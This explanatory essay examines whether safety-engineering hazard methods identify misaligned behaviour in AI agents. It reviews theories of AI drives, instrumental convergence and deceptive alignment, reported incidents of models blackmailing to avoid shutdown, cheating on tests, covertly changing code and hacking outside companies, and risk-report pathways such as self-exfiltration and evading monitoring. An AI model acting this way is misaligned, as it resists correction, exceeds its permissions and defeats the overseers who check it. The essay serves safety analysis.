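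Other points concerned the speed of human review. In the sources that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so a mistake made early in a four-hour session may go unseen for about four and a half hours.

The team also found that a named official can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has a matching power to cut back its use. This asymmetry may be less clear than the team suggests, because its table gives the same official authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. That authority could still be narrower than the power to withdraw a model already in use.

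Companies may have these controllers without having disclosed them, so Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that the controllers are missing. In a second pass, they compare each requirement with evidence such as research and whistleblower accounts, and treat anything still unknown as something a company should disclose.

An unassigned power to pause a model matters if the model starts misbehaving, but searching for gaps like this would not by itself lead anyone to suspect that it might. Misaligned behaviour was instead an input to STECA, because it was already in the document the team had compiled. That document records that models can evade monitoring, that companies recognise possible collusion between a monitoring model and the agent it watches, and that a California law requires developers to assess the risk of models circumventing oversight.

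### What came out of the STPA

The STPA is closer to a real test. Carlucci and colleagues treated three parties as controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. Including the agent was important because it made them consider when the agent's own actions would be unsafe, as well as when people might fail to stop it.

The three controllers have seven control actions in total, for which the researchers listed 22 unsafe versions. Their main example is a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. The command might be late because the safety team spotted the problem but needed several approvals to act, or because the warning was sitting in a queue.

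A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the team verified, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Three of these types closely resemble deceptive or power-seeking behaviour: deliberately false feedback, a process that takes evasive action when it detects an approaching shutdown, and a process that works around a restriction. The first is a case of wrong feedback, and the other two are cases of a system not responding as expected to a correct command. Both categories are ordinary STPA prompts that are not specific to AI, and an engineer could also apply them to a valve.

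There are two reasons to doubt that STPA found misaligned behaviour by itself. The researchers had already collected published accounts of models evading oversight. The language model had also probably learned about deceptive AI from its training data, so STPA may only have prompted it to repeat a familiar idea. But none of the hazards printed in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* involved deliberate deception, so models don't always raise the idea, and the STPA prompts may have helped.

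The causes that the team linked to the agent's own unsafe actions are also revealing:

| Unsafe action by the agent | Causes in the published list |
|---|---|
| Writes code with security flaws, backdoors or other harmful content | Too much trust in a process that has behaved well before |
| Runs commands beyond the scope of its task | Misunderstanding the task, or using information from the wrong context |
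| Keeps writing code after a stop order | Too much trust, misunderstanding the task, or a learned tendency to put finishing first |

Only the learned tendency to prioritise finishing the task clearly fits the definition of misaligned behaviour. The other causes listed are mistakes, even those given for backdoors. The HAZOP of the coding agent had the same problem, since a team could identify a false report and blame it on a misread log. An engineer working from this list would probably clarify the agent's instructions, which would help little if the agent had already understood them.

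### Ordinary variation that adds up

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with problems that build up when nothing has failed. Hollnagel described it in a 2012 book. Analysts describe a system as a set of functions, meaning activities such as writing or reviewing code. Each function can have six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Analysts connect two functions wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of the other, then consider what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range. "Resonance" is a result that these variations produce only in combination.

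Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Developers assign the work, the agent writes the code, reviewers approve it and monitors check the agent's activity. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the rules. The analysis produced four patterns.

In the first, several safeguards weaken at the same time. Permission exceptions accumulate, someone deletes monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the same number of reviewers face more code. Each change is sensible, but people make all of them under the same pressure to get work done. The effects multiply, as they did for the exhausted workers at the plant restart. If three independent checks each miss twice as much as before, together they miss eight times as much.

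The second pattern is sudden. A company upgrades the model overnight and leaves in place monitors that it calibrated for the old one.

The third pattern is a loop in which the agent reads the company's existing code before writing more. Over months, a growing share of the code, tests and documentation reflects the agent's own judgements, so any systematic bias becomes part of the standard for checking its later work. In the fourth pattern, reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. The explanation shapes what they expect to see, so even careful reviewers tend to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

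The team discarded two other candidates for reasons that add some credibility to the four it kept. One, about information leaving the company as a side effect, was unrealistic under the safeguards the team had assumed. The other was a matter of ordinary software quality management.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM is limited here because it assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that strategically adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so misaligned behaviour was neither an input to this part of the study nor a result of it. FRAM also normally assumes that technology varies little, but the team had to override that assumption because the agent's output varies as much as a person's, at machine speed.

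The patterns still matter if an agent is misaligned, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation cannot easily notice a false one. To detect these problems, the team recommends tracking measures such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the volume of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity. Because some of this data is sensitive, companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

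### Why the team set HAZOP aside

Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods before choosing these three. They rejected fault trees and FMEA for much the same reasons as Leveson, and added that fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also ruled out estimating probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into measurable steps.

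They object that HAZOP assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not deal with adversarial behaviour. The point about intent is fair, as the coding agent's vague repair ticket showed, though a team can write a better ticket.

The point about adversarial behaviour is a less convincing reason to choose one method over the other, because FRAM has the same weakness. HAZOP may have an advantage. Applying its guide word "reverse" to an agent's response to a stop order gives an agent that resists being stopped, whereas FRAM's assumption of good faith leads analysts away from that possibility. The team did not run a HAZOP of the same company, so the study provides no evidence about which method would have found more.

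### Causes that tests of the model cannot find

The best argument for these methods is that, once analysts have misaligned behaviour in mind, the methods help them find causes of harm that tests of the model alone do not. This holds whether or not the methods would lead analysts to consider misaligned behaviour unprompted. Carlucci and colleagues make this case for all three methods, because the findings concern the company around the model, which capability tests and alignment benchmarks do not examine.

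Suppose testers find that a model gives a false report on one task in 1,000, and a company uses it for 10,000 tasks a day, so it receives about ten false reports a day. If somebody has the authority to withdraw the model within five minutes of the first warning, the company will probably receive no more. If nobody knows who decides and withdrawal takes five days, it will receive about 50 more. The test result is the same in both cases, but an analyst using STECA would find the difference by asking who can withdraw the model, and one using STPA would find it by asking what happens if the command comes too late.

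Critics could reply that this is true almost by definition, since testing a model cannot show who has the authority to switch it off. None of the five studies made the harder comparison, which would be with a sensible manager who spends an afternoon listing what could go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their hazards and patterns occur in practice, and they do not rank them because they lack the data. They also expect that other analysts would produce a different set of hazards from the same sources, as the paired teams at the London clinic did.

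Mylius proposes a pilot that would partly answer the critics. One or two employees of an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat model, then compare the results with the hazards the company's current methods had found. The company would record the cost, the number of new scenarios and their severity. In ordinary software, two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of service reliability and found defects. If the analysis had come earlier, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

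Even without such a pilot, the argument seems right. Many of the causes are believable, and the remedies are often a small burden compared with the possible harm. A company can name the person who is allowed to withdraw a model, and recalibrate its monitors before an upgrade. The online shop can have its reviewer make the trial purchase before reading the agent's report.

### Input or output?

The STPA by Carlucci and colleagues comes closest to a case in which misaligned behaviour emerged from the analysis. A cleaner test, fairly easy to run with the same published material, would be to delete every reference to models evading oversight, give the remaining description to safety engineers with no background in AI risk, and see whether they identify that behaviour themselves.

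| Study | Was misaligned behaviour in the starting material? | What the analysis produced |
|---|---|---|
| Feakins and colleagues | Yes, as a given hazardous event | An argument about how to control it |
| Mylius | Yes, in the threat model | Human and organisational causes |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, in the prompts | Specific scenarios for a chat-monitoring agent |
| Rismani and colleagues | No | Malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and poor coordination, with no misaligned behaviour in the main text |
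| Carlucci and colleagues, STECA | Yes, in the description of the company | Missing controllers and incomplete control loops |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA | Not in the list of hazards, but the team's sources described it | False feedback, evasion of shutdown and workarounds, among 35 types of scenario |
| Carlucci and colleagues, FRAM | No, because the method assumes good faith | Four patterns, none of which requires misaligned behaviour |

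## How deceptive and power-seeking behaviour was first identified

In most hazard analyses of language models, the analysts had misaligned behaviour in mind before they started. They got the idea from a small body of theory, most of it older than the models. The theorists predicted that AI systems would resist being switched off, gather resources, and behave well only while that served some other aim. They made these predictions without using HAZOP or any similar method, and mostly without studying a particular design.

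### A chess robot with an off switch

Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

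Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, set out the steps with a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. He assumes that the robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. He then argues that a capable system will come to behave like the rational agent of economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off by its own standards. A system that can examine and change itself has a reason to remove flaws like this, and it ends up choosing the action with the highest expected utility:

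expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot will win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and that there is a 20% chance its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 wins. Blocking the socket would mean ten fewer wins but cut the chance of being unplugged to 1%, which gives 0.99 × 990, or about 980 expected wins. So the robot blocks the socket. It doesn't have to fear death to do this, and the calculation doesn't include its owner's wishes.

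The other drives follow from the same reasoning. More computers would let the robot play more games, so it has a reason to acquire them even if they belong to someone else. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if it let somebody change that goal to draughts.

Omohundro also described a simpler failure. If the programmers define the goal as a large number in the robot's win counter, the robot can increase the number without playing. The coding agent that rewrites a failing test does much the same thing.

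A HAZOP could have found the win counter problem. The counter is part of the design, its attribute is the number it holds, and the guide word "other than" suggests a number that rises without any games being played. The off-switch argument also starts from something like a "what if" question, but it is less like a HAZOP because the robot never departs from the goal its makers gave it and causes harm by pursuing that goal too well. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later restatement of the argument, Omohundro responds to roboticists' usual reassurance that they can always unplug the machine by considering that outcome from the robot's point of view.

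*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects the argument because of how programs are designed. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would make it better at chess but would never add "block the socket" to its options.

This objection is right about chess programs but much weaker against a coding agent, whose options include any command it can run on the shop's servers. It also suggests why a hazard study of the time would probably not have raised the danger. Engineers who examined a real chess program in 2008 would have correctly found that it had no way to resist being unplugged. Omohundro reached his conclusion by reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

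### Different goals, the same means

Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is true, we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will come to share human values.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to acquire resources. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for could use more resources to check and recheck that all 32 meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one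 before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, for example. If resources are hard to acquire, or equally strong rivals already hold them, expansion may not be worth the effort. He also says the thesis predicts what an agent will find useful, not the specific actions it will take. The philosopher Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

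Bostrom also gives three ways to predict what a very intelligent system will do. If its designers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, people can look at those goals. If the system is a copy of a human mind, they can look at that person's motives. They can also ask what would be useful to almost any agent, which requires no detailed knowledge of the system's goals.

HAZOP is closest to the first, because it starts from the designers' intent. Bostrom relies on the third, which let him write about power-seeking before there was a design to study but produces very general warnings. "Resource acquisition" is about as specific as "fire" on a checklist, and an engineer would still have to work out that the shop's agent might keep an administrator account. The nearest engineering equivalent to Bostrom's approach is probably the security method that Srivatanakul and colleagues published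 in 2004, which considers each actor's intent and capability.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goal will stop when its situation changes. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe how ordinary training might produce an agent like that.

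Developers shape a neural network's aims indirectly, by training it until it scores well on some measure, which the paper calls the "base objective". The paper is about trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. This learned objective, the "mesa-objective", may differ from the base objective, because training rewards a good score regardless of the objective that produced it. In "deceptive alignment", the network understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its mesa-objective.

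Suppose training leaves a coding agent with the aim of closing as many tickets as possible. During training, examiners check every repair by hand and adjust the network whenever they find a false one. An agent that understood this would make honest repairs, because a false one might lead the examiners to change its aim. Once it works for a shop where nobody checks by hand, false repairs would close more tickets. The examiners could not have told it apart from an honest agent by its training record, because both records would be perfect.

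This strategy makes sense only for a system that has an aim extending beyond the current task, can tell that training is changing it, and expects the checks to end. These conditions are demanding. The paper discusses when deceptive alignment could arise and how it might develop during training in separate sections.

Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning is closer to hazard identification than Bostrom's. They take an actual step in AI development and consider how it could work as intended and still produce a dangerous result. A HAZOP team could reason the same way if it had a node for training and an attribute such as "reason for good behaviour", since the guide word "other than" would suggest good behaviour for some other reason. But it is hard to see why anyone would choose that attribute unless they already had the idea.

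### What models have since done

Researchers have now observed much of the predicted behaviour, although mostly in tests.

The most striking examples come from simulations. In 2025 researchers reported scenarios in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In an updated report, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which leading models, acting as agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that the behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because the results depend heavily on the scenario.

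METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plots known incidents on two scales, deceptiveness and overreach. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted computing environment. It is broader than power-seeking, but the two scales together cover most of what the theorists worried about.

METR also ran a pilot assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), gives second-hand figures of 44 documented misalignment incidents and cheating in 16% of successes on hard tasks.

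More serious behaviour seems to be much rarer. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. According to the office's follow-up letter, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but at that rate a company doing 10,000 runs a day could expect one roughly every five days. In the same letter, the office asks Anthropic whether these three incidents are the only ones, and how one of its models attempted to obtain funds. The incidents came to light in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rate may not apply to ordinary work such as repairing a checkout page.

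Omohundro and Bostrom were right about much of the behaviour, but they may have been wrong about its usual cause, which they took to be an agent's pursuit of a stable goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across settings, though unusual prompts might still lead it to misbehave. An agent can cheat on a test without any long-term plan, because training rewarded passing tests. Training data also probably includes a great deal of writing about AI systems that resist shutdown, so models' behaviour in some of the simulations may be more imitation than strategy.

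### The guide-word table, checked with hindsight

The table below checks eight of the observed behaviours against the rows printed in the invented HAZOP of the coding agent, as the Finnish study checked known incidents against a method. It is an illustration rather than a measurement, and another judge could reasonably change several of the results.

| Observed behaviour | Closest row in the HAZOP | Result |
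|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat on hard tasks | Aim, "other than": it makes the tests pass instead of repairing the page | Raised specifically |
| Agents present guessed or simulated results as real | Report, "other than": it describes a repair that never happened | Raised specifically |
| Models covertly change code | Report, "part of": it does not mention the rewritten test | Raised specifically |
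| Models blackmail a user to avoid shutdown | Stop order, "reverse": it acts to prevent the stop | Raised only generically, with nothing about threatening people |
| Models break into outside companies | Permissions, "more": it uses a password it does not need | Raised only generically, because the row concerns the shop's own systems |
| A model tries to obtain funds | Aim, "as well as": it also pursues a second aim | Raised only generically |
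| Models mislabel transcripts to influence later events | Aim, "as well as": it also pursues a second aim | Raised only generically |
| Models help a user commit fraud | None | Not raised |

The table included three of the eight specifically (38%). Counting the generic results raises this to seven (88%), but that figure greatly overstates how much they add. "It also pursues a second aim" covers almost anything an agent might do, so it would give a manager no particular reason to restrict the agent's access to a bank account. Suokas and Pyy had the same reservation about entries such as "training may be inadequate".

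The HAZOP missed the fraud because the user wanted it. The study defined the agent's intended behaviour as what the shop asked for, so an agent that did what a dishonest employee asked did not count as deviating. An ordinary misuse category would have led analysts to the fraud immediately, which is a reason to use a taxonomy as well.

These results look better than they should because it is easy to match a row to a behaviour that has already happened. Whoever chose the four attributes also knew what people fear from AI agents, and the online shop's running example already included a rewritten test and a false report. The second team in that study, which used value, rate and timing, would have done far worse. Its row about a wrong ticket number might count as a generic match for false results, but it would have missed the other seven behaviours.

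The choice of incidents also favours the method. Researchers built shutdown scenarios partly because theorists had predicted that agents would resist being shut down. Researchers are less likely to test for a failure that no theorist had imagined, so it is less likely to be on the list of observed behaviours. The table and the list of incidents therefore draw on many of the same ideas, and it would be surprising if they disagreed.

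One bias works against the method, because the printed table covers only eight of the 28 prompts. A real team that worked through all 28 might have described some of the generic deviations in more detail.

### Risk reports that start from misalignment

Developers no longer need a hazard identification method to recognise misaligned behaviour as a possible failure. In some of their risk reports, they assume it could happen and consider what it might lead to. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) examined several pathways to catastrophic harm and stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, its apparent goals and the company's ability to detect bad behaviour.

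The February 2026 report uses a similar approach. Its threat model is an AI that has powerful access within an organisation and uses it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight pathways and rates the factors that make each one less likely to end in catastrophe:

| Pathway | Reassurance from the model's lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring and similar safeguards |
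|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside the company for a long time | Moderate | Weak |
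| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Influencing decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic chose these as intermediate outcomes that could make a later catastrophe more likely. Most of the pathways concern its own use of its models, partly because the models get powerful access there first and partly because "instrumentally-convergent goals like self-preservation" are likely to be most salient there. The second reason draws on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

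Anthropic calls the listed pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. It says that the space of such risks is not deeply understood and does not claim that the list is complete, but it does claim that these pathways, together with others that the same mitigations address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

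That claim is about the share of risk covered, not the share of hazards found, and nobody can check it without knowing how much risk is left uncovered.

The eight cases are also not fully independent. Monitoring gives only weak reassurance for three of the pathways, while the model's lack of inclination gives at least moderate reassurance for all eight. If the tests of the model's inclinations had missed a hidden aim, all eight cases would be weaker, much as a single hidden aim could cause several deviations in a HAZOP. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of dependence, writing that its evidence about training, alignment, safeguards and capabilities supports its assessment of most of the pathways, and that a substantial change in any of these could substantially increase the risk.

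Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, it clarified that some paragraphs concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks.

The company's August report kept essentially the same eight pathways. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how that report divides the expected harm from misalignment:

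total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately.

A missed hazard would fall under the middle term. Anthropic argues that this term is low because its threat modelling is sufficient. The LessWrong post criticises this argument as unsatisfying and little more than an assurance that the company tried its best to think of pathways. That may be a little harsh, since the February report also argued that its mitigations would work against similar pathways. But the criticism does identify the weak point, because the two London workshops showed that a team's failure to think of anything else is not good evidence that nothing else exists.

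The break-ins at outside companies are a small test of the list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August edition raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In a later document on new models, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. None of the eight pathways clearly describes a model that breaks into an unrelated company during a test. The nearest describes a model that copies itself to an outside server, which is a different act. The incidents led Anthropic to change the rating but not to add a pathway. Anthropic can fairly reply that the list covers routes to catastrophe and that these incidents were not catastrophic.

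### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of these documents. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

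METR's October 2026 review of the August report's misalignment section is the most relevant to hazard identification. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

An inspector might similarly agree that a chemical plant is safe because its tanks are too small to cause a disaster. That would be little evidence of the quality of the plant's HAZOP, and it would stop being reassuring once the company bought bigger tanks. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the same kind of reassurance may not last long. METR's doubt is also about more than missing pathways, because a company can list the right pathway and still be unable to tell whether a model has begun to follow it.

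Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of risk management for the most capable AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They describe HAZOP, FMEA and the structured what-if technique as established options for identifying risks, but warn that these methods are hard to apply to general-purpose AI because engineers developed them for bounded, predictable systems. They also cite earlier researchers' advice that taxonomies help reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and probably over-represent the events that attract the most attention.

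The review lists five open problems in identifying risks. Ziosi and colleagues think AI challenges traditional risk management itself in three of them: unknown risks and complex interactions, unprecedented events, and harms that emerge only after other companies build a model into their products. A fourth concerns how well safeguards work when few have a long record of use.

The remaining problem is putting existing knowledge into practice. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it undermines safeguards. The companies give less systematic attention to what a particular deployment allows the model to do and how people work with it. This is almost the reverse of the problem with CISA's three categories. These companies list deception and sabotage as risks, but may not have checked which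 passwords the agent can read or who is supposed to switch it off. A HAZOP or an STPA is well suited to finding such gaps, and analysts could find them without having read Omohundro or Bostrom.
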